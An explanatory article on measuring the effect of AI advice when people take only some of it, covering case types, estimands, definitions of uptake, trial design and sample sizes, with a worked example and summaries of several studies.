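# Estimating the effect of an AI advisor when people accept only some of its advice

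## How a person filters an AI's advice, and a worked example used throughout

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, sometimes because the law requires it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's suggested finding, a judge sets bail with a risk score available, a support agent edits a drafted reply, and a programmer keeps three of the ten lines of code a model suggests.

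People rarely take all of an advisor's advice. Researchers call the adoption of a piece of advice uptake, and it can be partial in two ways. A doctor may accept 75 recommendations out of 100 and overrule the rest. Or the doctor may move only part of the way towards a single recommendation. A doctor who would have prescribed 100 mg, sees a recommendation of 200 mg and settles on 130 mg has moved 30% of the way. This fraction is the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists beside simpler counts of how often people change their answer. A study has to state which kind of uptake it measures. With yes-or-no decisions, a person either adopts a recommendation or doesn't, so it matters which recommendations they adopt.

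When a person filters an AI's advice, the results depend on both of them. If a hospital's diagnoses improve after it installs a diagnostic model, the improvement depends on the quality of the advice and on which advice the doctors choose to take. Careful doctors can discard bad advice before it affects a patient, and excellent advice changes nothing if everybody ignores it. The model's benchmark score is not enough to determine its effect on diagnoses because, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, standalone accuracy does not show what happens once a person has the algorithm as a tool.

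### Three systems and their notation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of deciding: the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone. The data come from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can leave on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in a random subset of hearings.

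Their notation, lightly adapted, needs only a few letters:

- Z is 1 if the person sees the advice and 0 if not.
- A is the advice itself, yes or no.
- D(0) is the decision the person would make without seeing the advice, and D(1) the decision the same person would make in the same case after seeing it.
- Y is the result, and Y(d) is the result that decision d would bring.

The person alone therefore achieves Y(D(0)), the person with the AI achieves Y(D(1)), and the AI alone would achieve Y(A). Some papers write R instead of A for the advice, including *Triage Score* (2026), which compares the same three systems.

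A has a value in every case, including those where Z is 0, as long as the software runs in the background and records what it would have recommended. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. It takes little effort, and without it an evaluator cannot tell how often people would have reached the AI's answer on their own.

Writing the result as Y(d), without Z, also assumes that the advice can affect the result only by changing the decision. In the bail trial, this requires that arrested people not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might change their behaviour. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the assumption also fails when advice changes how someone carries out a decision, such as its timing. For example, a surgeon who would operate anyway might do so a day sooner after reading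 the advice.

### Potential outcomes, confounding and random assignment

D(0) and D(1) are potential outcomes, the decisions a judge would make in a case under each condition. A judge hears a case only once, with or without the recommendation, so we observe only one of the two decisions. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can't calculate the effect of the advice on one particular hearing, but we can estimate its average effect over many hearings, provided that the hearings with advice resemble those without it.

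Comparing the cases where the person accepted the advice with the cases where they rejected it can mislead, because the person chose which advice to accept using information that also bears on the result. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is grey and short of breath when the AI has only the laboratory values. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this private information as a confounder, a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. If doctors tend to accept advice in straightforward cases, and those cases tend to go well, accepted advice will look good even where it added nothing.

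Random assignment deals with part of this. If a coin toss decides whether the person sees the advice (Z), the two groups of cases (the "arms" of the trial) contain on average the same mix of easy and hard problems, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from showing the advice. But the person still chooses whether to accept the advice, so comparing accepted with rejected advice is just as confounded inside a randomised trial as outside one.

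The comparison also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in other cases. This is doubtful when the same doctor sees the tool every day, because people learn. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 examined whether the effect changes with repeated exposure or persists after the tool is removed.

### Four types of case

Comparing D(0) and D(1) with the advice sorts every case into one of four types.

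- In an agreeing case the person would decide as the AI advises with or without seeing the advice.
- In a moved case the person adopts the advised decision only because they saw the advice.
- In a refused case the person decides against the advice whether or not they see it.
- In a reversed case the person would have matched the advice unprompted, and seeing it pushes them the other way.

Statisticians who study drug trials call the corresponding groups always-takers, compliers, never-takers and defiers. Wang and Baiocchi prefer "always aligned", "yielding", "never aligned" and "contrarian", because a doctor who overrules an algorithm is not being noncompliant. Each type describes how a doctor responds to advice about a particular case, so the same doctor can agree about one patient and refuse the advice about the next. These responses can also change over time. A doctor who has watched the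 tool make mistakes for two months may refuse advice in March that would have changed their decision in January.

Reversed cases complicate the arithmetic, and many analyses assume there are none. McLaughlin and Spiess make this assumption because moving away from a recommendation is hard to explain unless the algorithm is badly designed or the decision-maker has perverse incentives. That is plausible for most tools, though a judge who resents the software might sometimes move away from its recommendations.

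### The worked example

The worked example is a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases in each arm. Each case needs a yes-or-no decision, and the evaluator can check afterwards which answer was correct. Y is 1 when the decision is correct. The two arms have exactly the same make-up, to keep chance out of the numbers, and there are no reversed cases.

| Type of case | Decision without advice | Decision with advice | Cases per arm | Person alone correct | AI alone correct | Person with AI correct |
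|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | matches A | matches A | 600 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Moved | differs from A | matches A | 150 | 45 | 105 | 105 |
| Refused | differs from A | differs from A | 250 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Reversed | matches A | differs from A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 1,000 | 735 | 745 | 795 |

The table needs only two inputs per row, the number of cases and the number in which the AI is right. In the 600 agreeing cases everyone reaches the same decision, so all three systems are right in the same 540. In the other 400 the person's unaided decision is the opposite of the advice, and with only two possible answers exactly one of them is correct. The AI is right in 105 of the 150 moved cases, so the person alone is right in the remaining 45. It is right in 100 of the 250 refused cases, so the person is right in 150. Adding up:

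- person alone: 540 + 45 + 150 = 735, or 73.5%
- AI alone: 540 + 105 + 100 = 745, or 74.5%
- person with AI: 540 + 105 + 150 = 795, or 79.5%

The person and the AI are almost equally good, but together they do better than either alone because of how the person filters the advice. The AI is right in 90% of the cases where the two agree, 70% of those where the person switches to the AI's answer, and 40% of those where the person refuses it. This person therefore mostly gives way when the AI is right and mostly refuses when it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess split a joint result into what the recommendations would achieve if carried out directly and what the human response to them adds. Here the recommendations would achieve 74.5% and the human response adds 5.0 points. Those points come from the refusals, which produce 150 correct decisions, whereas following the AI in those cases would have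 produced 100.

The gain over the person alone is 6.0 points, all of it from the moved cases. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering the advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting it separately from the effect on those who used the AI.

With the same AI and the same unaided person, a different filter can make the joint score worse than either of them alone. If the person keeps their own answer in the 150 cases and accepts the AI's in the 250, the joint score becomes 540 + 45 + 100 = 685, or 68.5%. A perfect filter would pick the correct side in all 400 disagreements and score 94%, and one that always picked the wrong side would score 54%. An evaluator who mistook the joint score for the model's accuracy could report anything from 54% to 94% for a model that is right 74.5% of the time.

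The example is easier than real court data in one respect, because it includes the correct answers, which courts don't have. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody observes what the arrested person would have done on a signature bond, so the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can check. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat this selective labels problem as the main obstacle in their trial.

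### Agreement and influence

In the arm where people see the advice, 750 final decisions (75%) match it. In 600 of these cases the person already agreed with the AI, and in 150 the advice changed the decision. In the other arm, where nobody sees the advice, 600 decisions still match it, because two competent judges of the same evidence often reach the same view. The advice therefore changed 15% of decisions. A report that concluded from the 75% match rate that people follow the AI three times out of four would overstate its influence, because 60% of decisions would have matched anyway.

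The bail trial is similar. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of the 948 hearings where the judge had it (75.5%), and in 659 of the 943 hearings where the judge did not (69.9%). Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the difference at 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net figure, the share of moved cases minus the share of reversed ones, so it could hide some cases in which seeing the recommendation led the judge to decide against it.

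Laboratory researchers know the problem and use two standard measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the number of decisions in which people switched to the AI's answer divided by the number in which they initially disagreed with it. In the worked example, it is 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance itself this way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Under their definition, the level of reliance is undefined when the two match.

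Agreement can be much higher than switching. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from three AIs at once, and found that average agreement ranged from 67% to 97% across tasks and conditions, while average switching ranged from 28% to 84%. In one condition, final answers matched the advice 91% of the time, but people who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it in only 56% of cases.

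To count switches directly, a researcher must ask for an answer before showing the advice. When there are no first answers, a researcher can use a control group that gets no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the actual shift by the room for change, which is the share of unadvised people who disagree with the AI. For the totals in the worked example, this gives (75 − 60) / (100 − 60), again 37.5%. The paper sets the rate to zero in any case where advised people moved away from the recommendation, which is convenient but hides those reversals.

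None of these figures measures whether people switch to the AI's answer when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) criticizes both fractions for this, each of which appears in 8 of the 22 studies it reviewed. A person who switched in 150 cases where the AI was wrong would have the same switch fraction, 37.5%, as one who switched in 150 cases where it was right.

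### What the evaluator can see

We normally can't tell which row of the table a case belongs to, because its type depends on both D(0) and D(1), and we observe only one of them. If someone sees the advice and decides in line with it, the case may be agreeing or moved. If someone doesn't see the advice and decides differently from it, the case may be moved or refused.

The evaluator normally has only the arm totals, 735 and 795 correct decisions, and many different tables fit them. In one such table, the 600 agreeing cases stay as they were, but 300 cases are moved, with the AI right in 180, and 100 are refused, with the AI right in 25. The person alone is then right in 540 + 120 + 75 = 735 cases, the person with the AI in 540 + 180 + 75 = 795, and the AI alone in 540 + 180 + 25 = 745. All three accuracies are the same as before, but the advice changes twice as many decisions.

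Storing the advice is enough to distinguish these two tables, because decisions match the shown advice 75% of the time in the original and 90% in the alternative. But it isn't enough for every pair of tables if reversed cases can occur. For example, a table with 550 agreeing, 200 moved, 200 refused and 50 reversed cases has the same match rates as the original, 60% without the advice and 75% with it.

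## Deciding which effect to estimate

In the worked example, the AI's effect on accuracy is 6, 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on what we compare. All three figures are correct, but they measure different effects. A fourth figure measures the effect of the person's filtering.

| Decision to make | Comparison | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Should we deploy the tool? | Person with AI against person alone, all cases | 79.5% − 73.5% = +6.0 points |
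| Should we automate the decision? | AI alone against person alone, all cases | 74.5% − 73.5% = +1.0 point |
| Is the advice's influence good? | With advice against without it, moved cases only | 70% − 30% = +40 points |
| Can we reduce oversight? | Person with AI against AI alone, all cases | 79.5% − 74.5% = +5.0 points |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the effect of offering it to doctors. Its doctors will ignore some of the advice, as doctors did in the trial, so the estimate should include the cases where doctors ignored it.

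The second figure is the effect of following all the advice, compared with people working without the tool. It is small because doing so gains 60 correct decisions in the moved cases but loses 50 in the refused ones. If people already use the tool, the relevant comparison is between the AI alone and people advised by it, and automation would lower accuracy by 5.0 points.

The 40 points apply only to the 150 cases in which the advice changed the decision. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, the gain is the same 6.0 points as in the first row. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 40 points, but a buyer might wrongly expect accuracy to rise that much across all cases.

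The last figure, 50 extra correct decisions per 1,000 cases, is the effect of the person's filtering. That is one extra correct decision for every 20 cases the person reviews. If a review takes six minutes, each extra correct decision takes two hours of work, which is worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but probably not for sorting support tickets. Reviewing only the cases where the person refuses the advice would gain just as much, but nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

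### Estimands and intercurrent events

Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients stop taking their pills or add other medicines. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, agreed on a framework for stating exactly which effect a trial sets out to estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance adopting it, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), distinguishes the estimand (the quantity we want to know) from the estimator (the method of calculating it) and the estimate (the resulting number). Researchers should choose the estimand first and design the trial around it. They may have to revise it if no feasible trial could estimate it reliably, but they should not choose it to fit whatever data are available.

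An estimand specifies the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable measured for each subject, and the summary that compares the groups. In the worked example, the estimand might be the difference in the percentage of correct decisions between people who see the advice and people who don't, among all cases of this kind. This definition still doesn't settle how to handle cases in which the person rejects the advice.

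The FDA guidance calls such complications intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, if a patient takes a second painkiller, a low pain score is only weak evidence that the first one worked, and if a patient dies, there is no later score.

Although the guidance is about medicines, a person's rejection of AI advice fits the definition because it happens after the advice appears and changes what the result means. If a doctor overrules the AI and the patient recovers, the recovery is not evidence that the advice was good. The rejection is not a flaw in the trial, since doctors will overrule the AI in ordinary practice too. If a trial pressed doctors to accept all the advice, a hospital would learn less from it about what to expect.

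An evaluator can define the event more narrowly, by its reason, degree or timing. A doctor who overrules the AI because of a patient's allergy is different from one who never saw the advice because the screen froze, but we can separate them only if someone records the reason. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) treats the users of a medical AI as study participants alongside the patients, and gives users' reasons for departing from its recommendation as an example of the data to collect.

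### Five ways to handle a rejection

The FDA guidance describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each turns the same trial into an answer to a different question.

Under the treatment policy strategy, the evaluator uses the result whether or not the person accepted the advice. This gives the effect of offering the tool, which is 6.0 points.

A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the rejection, and the scenario has to be specific. The guidance's example, "if the patient does not take additional medication", could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the doctor does not reject the advice" is just as ambiguous. It could describe automation, where a rule forces the doctor to accept the advice. The AI's answer then stands in all 250 refused cases, and accuracy is 74.5%. It could also describe a better model, which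 nobody has built, that is right in those 250 cases and that the doctor can see is right. Accuracy is then 540 + 105 + 250 = 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

The guidance also expresses doubt about scenarios that could not happen in practice, such as patients continuing a drug they had to stop because of its side effects. Likewise, the effect of doctors accepting advice they believe will harm the patient is of little interest unless someone plans to remove the doctors' right to refuse it.

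A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Suppose we count a case as a success only if the person adopts the advice and the decision is correct. The arm with advice scores 540 + 105 = 645, or 64.5%. People in the arm without advice have nothing to reject, so its score stays at 73.5%, and a tool that improves decisions appears to lower the success rate by 9.0 percentage points. The composite wrongly counts 150 correct refusals as failures. It makes more sense for a tool that drafts replies to customers, where a discarded draft does waste the agent's time.

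The while-on-treatment strategy uses only results from before the event. It doesn't suit the worked example, where each case has one decision and no earlier results. It could suit a study of a programmer who works with a coding assistant for three weeks and then switches it off, if we want to know how productive the programmer was during those three weeks. The evaluator should also report how long people kept the assistant on, because a tool that most people abandon after two days could still look good on those two days.

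A principal stratum strategy restricts the population to cases defined by whether the event would occur under each treatment. If the event is "the decision differs from the advice", the principal strata are the four types of case, and the effect in the moved cases is 40 points.

This differs from selecting the cases in which people actually accepted the advice. The FDA guidance warns that analyzing only the subjects who followed the protocol may not correspond to any relevant estimand, because those who follow it under one treatment may differ from those who follow it under the other.

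None of the five strategies produces the effect of filtering, because that requires a different alternative treatment, the AI alone.

Researchers should choose their strategy before they see the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that researchers who haven't fixed their estimand can switch between effects after seeing the data, which raises the risk of false positives. In the worked example, such a researcher could report 1, 6 or 40 points as the main result, and each figure would be calculated correctly.

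### What counts as uptake

An evaluator who wants to count rejections has to define uptake first. Uptake could mean opening the tool, reading its advice, adopting the advice with edits or adopting it unchanged, and the evaluator can count any of these per user, per case or per message.

Suppose that 20 support agents receive a tool that drafts replies, and that they handle 1,000 conversations containing 5,000 outgoing messages. Eighteen agents open the tool at least once. They read drafts in 600 conversations and send at least one draft in 450. In total they send 1,000 drafts, 600 of them edited and 400 unchanged. Uptake is then:

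- 90% of agents, if opening the tool counts
- 60% of conversations, if reading a draft counts
- 45% of conversations, if sending a draft counts
- 20% of messages, if edited drafts count
- 8% of messages, if only unchanged drafts count

The choice of what counts as uptake also changes the result, because the usual estimate of the complier-average effect divides the effect of access by the uptake that access produced. If access to the tool raises the share of resolved conversations by 3 points, the estimated effect is 5.0 points when uptake means reading a draft and 6.7 points when it means sending one. The second figure is valid only if reading a draft without sending it doesn't affect whether the conversation is resolved, which is doubtful because an agent may discard a draft but still use its idea.

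The definition of uptake also determines who the compliers are. If uptake means using a tool that the control group can't get, everyone who uses it when offered is a complier. But if it means deciding as the AI advises, only the moved cases are compliers.

The researcher also needs a rule for drafts that agents edit. An agent who corrects one word has clearly adopted the draft, unlike one who keeps only the greeting. For edits between these extremes, the researcher must set a threshold or measure how much of the text the agent kept. Setting the threshold after seeing the results gives the researcher another way to choose which effect to report.

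### Partial uptake in a pension experiment

For some decisions, a yes-or-no definition of acceptance loses most of the information. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on their portfolio's performance in a simulation. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI, with or without a short explanation, and could revise their own. Both the type of portfolio and the presence of an explanation were random. The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024, so people used to today's much stronger models might respond differently.

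Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. To measure how far they moved, the researchers used a version of the weight of advice for several numbers at once. If w is the first portfolio, r the recommendation and v the final portfolio, each a list of eleven percentages, the weight is

β = (v − w) · (r − w) / |r − w|²

The formula calculates a weight, which is the part of a person's change that points towards the recommendation, as a fraction of the full distance to it. The weight is 1 for someone who adopts the recommendation exactly and 0 for someone who changes nothing. It averaged 0.51 among people who revised, and 0.41 when those who changed nothing were included. Changes that the AI had not suggested accounted for close to half of the squared length of the average revision.

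These figures describe how people changed their portfolios after seeing advice, but some might have done so on a second look anyway. To get a causal estimate from the random assignment, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1) and compared the two groups' average final positions, adjusting for where they had started. The average difference was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.43, so about 37% of the difference in advice "passed through" to people's decisions. The explanation had no reliable effect on this share.

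Uptake in this experiment could therefore be reported as 81% (any revision), about 77% (any move towards the advice), 41% (the average weight) or 37% (pass-through). Pass-through also varied by portfolio feature. It was 39% for expected return and 28% for the number of products held, and the researchers detected none for the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. A study that recorded only whether people "accepted" the advice could not show these differences.

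The experiment had no group without advice, so it estimates the effect of receiving one recommendation instead of the other, not the effect of access to an AI advisor. Choosing a portfolio has no single correct answer, so the four types of case don't apply directly. An evaluator would first have to decide how large a change in the portfolio counts as adoption, or else estimate an effect for each degree of adoption.

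### What the standards ask researchers to state

Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT for reports of randomised trials, and in 2020 an extension called CONSORT-AI added 14 items for trials of AI. Under one item, a report should explain how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions, including any difference between intended and actual use. Under another, it should include an analysis of the AI's errors or the reason for not doing one. Neither item requires an acceptance rate, so a trial could comply by describing the workflow in a paragraph. CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since updated.

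*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, contains 33 guidelines. It recommends that researchers define compliance in measurable terms, track partial compliance with activity logs or screen recordings, and check whether compliance differs between the groups, since people in the control group can often open a free chatbot. It also recommends that, before collecting data, researchers list plausible ways the tool could fail, including people not adopting it, and say how they would detect each one. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

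The guidelines' example definition of compliance, using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks, is questionable because it measures use, not adoption. A programmer who consults the assistant on every task and deletes everything it writes would count as compliant. The guidelines also recommend the complier-average effect as a "sensitivity check" on the intention-to-treat effect, which is questionable too. In the FDA framework, a sensitivity analysis tests the assumptions behind an estimate of the same estimand, but these are two estimands, and the guidelines' glossary describes them as answering different questions. In the worked example, the complier-average effect is 40 points and the intention-to-treat effect is 6.0, and the gap between them doesn't make either less reliable.

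The guidelines also provide a template sentence for reporting a result. It covers the population, type of access, effect size, outcome, comparison and study period, but not uptake. Following the FDA guidance would add uptake, since that guidance calls for the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group. For the worked example, a complete statement might read: "Showing the advice raised the share of correct decisions by 6.0 percentage points compared with not showing it. Final decisions matched the advice in 75% of cases when people saw it and in 60% when they did not."

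## Designing a study in which uptake can be measured

An evaluator can calculate that the advice changed 15% of decisions only if the software also stored the advice it withheld. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the trial what to randomise, what to record, and when to ask people for their answers.

### Randomising by case, session or user

Randomising by case means the same doctor sees advice about some patients and not about others. This design needs the fewest cases, because differences in skill between doctors affect both arms equally. But doctors learn from the tool. If it keeps flagging a sign that a doctor used to overlook, the doctor will start looking for that sign in every patient, and the unadvised cases will no longer show how the doctor would have worked without ever using the tool.

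An evaluator can instead switch the tool on or off for a whole session, such as a shift or a clinic. This suits a coding assistant, which a programmer uses continuously and can't easily put away for one decision. But what people learn from the tool in one session carries over to the next, just as it does between cases, and a trial has far fewer sessions than cases to randomise.

Randomising by user keeps the control group away from the tool, but contamination can still occur when colleagues pass on what they have learned from it or when people without the tool open a free chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence each other. If doctors on a ward discuss every patient, researchers should randomise whole wards.

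Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how little AI use can differ between treatment and control groups. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its own agent, Claude Code. In that group, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks. Access raised AI use for these tasks by only 7 to 11 percentage points, partly because many people in the control group used AI anyway and partly because most people with access didn't use it for these tasks. After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. The 14% is the effect of free access for people who could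 also get AI elsewhere, and the effect of using AI rather than working without it could be much larger.

In the worked example, suppose that hints from colleagues change the control group's decisions in 60 of the 150 moved cases, and that 70% of the changed decisions are right, as in the advice arm. The control group then gains 24 correct decisions and scores 75.9%, so the measured effect falls from 6.0 points to 3.6.

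Randomising by user also requires more cases, because results from the same user are correlated. If each user handles m cases, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is that correlation. With 50 cases per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45.

### Generating the advice in both arms

Storing the model's advice in the control arm, without showing it to doctors, gives the rate of unprompted agreement, which is 60% in the worked example. This works only if the model receives the same information at the same point in both arms. Suppose the model runs before the diagnosis in the treatment arm but overnight in the control arm, when the file already contains the doctor's notes. It may then repeat the doctor's own conclusion. If this raised the control match rate from 60% to 68%, the advice would appear to change 7% of decisions instead of 15%.

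Silent advice is easy to produce for a risk score or a scan reader, which respond to a fixed input. It is harder for a chatbot, because the advice depends on what the person asks. A tool that drafts replies to customers is in between. It can draft an answer to a customer's first message in both arms, but once two agents reply differently, the conversations diverge and later drafts are no longer comparable.

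The researchers also have to decide whether anyone reads the stored advice during the trial. A model whose advice is hidden from the doctor may flag a tumour that the doctor missed. Telling the doctor contaminates the control arm, but withholding the advice may harm the patient, so a medical trial needs a rule for such cases before it starts.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

Psychologists often use the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers a question, sees advice and answers again. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure for eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option and rated their confidence, saw the AI's message, and then saw the question again with their first choice already filled in. In the last two tasks, the AI always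 recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, which required knowing the first answer. Because the advice always disagreed with that answer, the acceptance rate in these tasks equaled the switch fraction.

If the first answer is D(0) and the final one is D(1), the two answers show the type of every case, including the reversed cases that match rates don't show. But asking for a first answer may change both answers. People may defend their first choice once they have committed to it, and keeping it is easiest if it is already filled in. People who know that advice is coming may also put less effort into the first answer. And some would change their minds on a second look even without advice.

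Researchers can measure these effects by randomising the procedure. One group answers first and then sees the advice, while another sees the advice at once. If 60% of decisions would match the advice without anyone seeing it, and the match rises to 75% in the second group but 70% in the first, then asking for an initial answer has reduced the advice's influence from 15 points to 10. A third group, which answers twice without any advice, shows how often people change their minds unprompted. Without these extra groups, a before-and-after study measures uptake under a procedure that most workplaces don't use. Recording two answers also takes time, which matters if a radiologist has to do it for every scan.

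### Varying the advice

Researchers can randomise what the advisor recommends rather than whether people see advice, as in the pension experiment with its two portfolios. Everyone then sees a recommendation, so any effect of merely being advised, such as deciding more slowly, is the same in both groups.

McLaughlin and Spiess treat "no recommendation" as a third option alongside "yes" and "no", so each case has three potential decisions. In the worked example, suppose people see the AI's usual recommendation in half the cases and its opposite in the other half. When they see the usual recommendation, their decisions match it 75% of the time. When they see the opposite, they keep their own answer in the 150 cases that the usual recommendation would have changed, but they change some of the 600 answers that already agreed with it. If they change 100 of those, decisions match the usual recommendation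 only 50% of the time. Which recommendation people see therefore determines 25% of decisions, although access to the real tool changes only 15%. The larger effect is easier to detect, but part of it is a response to recommendations that the model would never have given.

It also exposes people to advice that the researchers expect to be worse, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but not in a hospital. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two reasonable advisors. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and varied the recommendation algorithm across people. People did best with an algorithm that assumed they would follow recommendations only when uncertain. They outperformed both unaided people and any of the algorithms alone. A trial of access to a single algorithm could not have shown how much the result depends on fitting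 the advice to how people filter it.

### Running the model alone

An evaluator who can check the correct answer later can score the AI on its own using only the stored advice. A hospital can collect this advice before launch, without showing it to doctors. Comparing the doctors' own results before and after launch gives weaker evidence, because patients, staff and the model may change in the meantime.

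When the decision affects which outcomes the evaluator can observe, the study may need a third arm in which the system carries out its own advice. This is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, a company could let a model assign support tickets to departments, since staff can reassign a misrouted ticket. It could also let a coding agent work alone on a copy of the software. Few hospitals or courts would allow such an arm for decisions about surgery or bail.

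### Withholding advice from people who are used to it

A doctor who normally works with a tool and loses it for one patient is in a different position from a doctor who has never had it. The first may have learned from the tool or become less practiced at working without it. That doctor may also draw conclusions from the absence of advice. If the tool usually warns about dangerous drug combinations, the doctor may assume that a combination is safe when no warning appears. Researchers who withhold advice at random should therefore tell participants that its absence carries no information.

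Wolczynski and colleagues tested how withholding advice on some tasks affects acceptance of later advice. In half of the study's conditions, the AI gave advice on every task. In the other half, participants were told that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and it then withheld advice on two randomly chosen tasks, displaying "No advice available". The researchers measured acceptance on two later tasks where everyone received advice. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, acceptance was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, respectively. The effect of selective advice differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the drop among the 340 could be due to chance.

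So withholding advice in some cases can change uptake in others, and a trial that randomises by case may measure a different level of uptake than a hospital would see if the tool were always on. The experiment had no group that never had the tool, so it doesn't show how withholding advice in some cases changes the quality of decisions made without it.

Experience with an AI tool could make people better or worse at working without it. One of the researchers on a 2025 experiment on programmers, in a comment reproduced on developer Simon Willison's weblog, pointed out that long experience with AI might make people worse at programming without it. The measured benefit of AI would then rise even if people with AI did no better than before. In the worked example, if doctors used to the tool scored 71.5% on unadvised cases instead of 73.5%, the measured effect would be 8.0 points instead of 6.0.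 If the tool had taught them enough to score 75.5%, the effect would be 4.0 points.

A hospital deciding whether to introduce the tool needs a comparison with doctors who have never had it, while one that wants to know what happens if the tool fails needs a comparison with doctors who are used to it but must work without it. Researchers can make both comparisons by randomising doctors to have the tool or not, then withholding the advice in random cases from those who have it. The difference in outcomes between the withheld cases and the cases of doctors without the tool is the effect of having become used to it.

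### How many cases the study needs

Most cases in a trial of access provide little information about the advice, because the advice doesn't change the decision. If access changes a share c of decisions and improves accuracy in those cases by δ, the effect on average accuracy over all cases is c × δ. In the worked example, this is 15% × 40 points = 6.0 points.

For a comparison of two accuracies, p₀ without advice and p₁ with it, the usual formula for the number of cases per arm is

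n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₀ = 73.5% and p₁ = 79.5%, n is about 780. The denominator is the square of c × δ, so the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/c² as c, the share of changed decisions, falls.

| Share of decisions that access changes (c) | Growth in sample, 1/c² | Cases per arm |
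|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 18 |
| 50% | 4 | 70 |
| 30% | 11 | 195 |
| 15% | 44 | 780 |
| 5% | 400 | 7,000 |

The table keeps δ at 40 points and the term in square brackets at its value in the worked example, though in practice that term changes slightly. If the advice changed every decision and raised accuracy from 30% to 70%, the trial would need 21 cases per arm instead of 18.

If contamination, such as hints from colleagues, reduces the difference in uptake from 15 points to 9, the 1/c² rule implies that the trial needs 2.8 times as many cases. In Anthropic's trial, access raised the use of AI for analysis by 7 points. If only that extra use mattered, the trial would need about 200 times as many cases as one in which access raised use by 100 points. Access may also have deepened the work of people who already used AI, so the real factor could be smaller. Still, the finding that access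 did not lead to more papers within six months is weak evidence that AI doesn't help people write them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number of cases needed from 780 to about 1,320. Randomising by doctor, with the factor of 3.45 calculated above, raises it from 780 to about 2,700, or 54 doctors per arm with 50 cases each.

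Asking people for a first answer reduces the number of cases a trial needs. The software can compare that answer with the stored advice and, only when the two differ, toss a coin to decide whether to show the advice. They differ in 400 of every 1,000 cases, and in those cases people are right 48.75% of the time alone and 63.75% with advice. Detecting this difference takes 168 disagreements per arm, or about 840 cases in total, compared with 1,560 for the ordinary design. An evaluator who treats the first answers as the control group would need only about 310 cases, but could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering the answer.

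### METR's experiments and the people who stayed out

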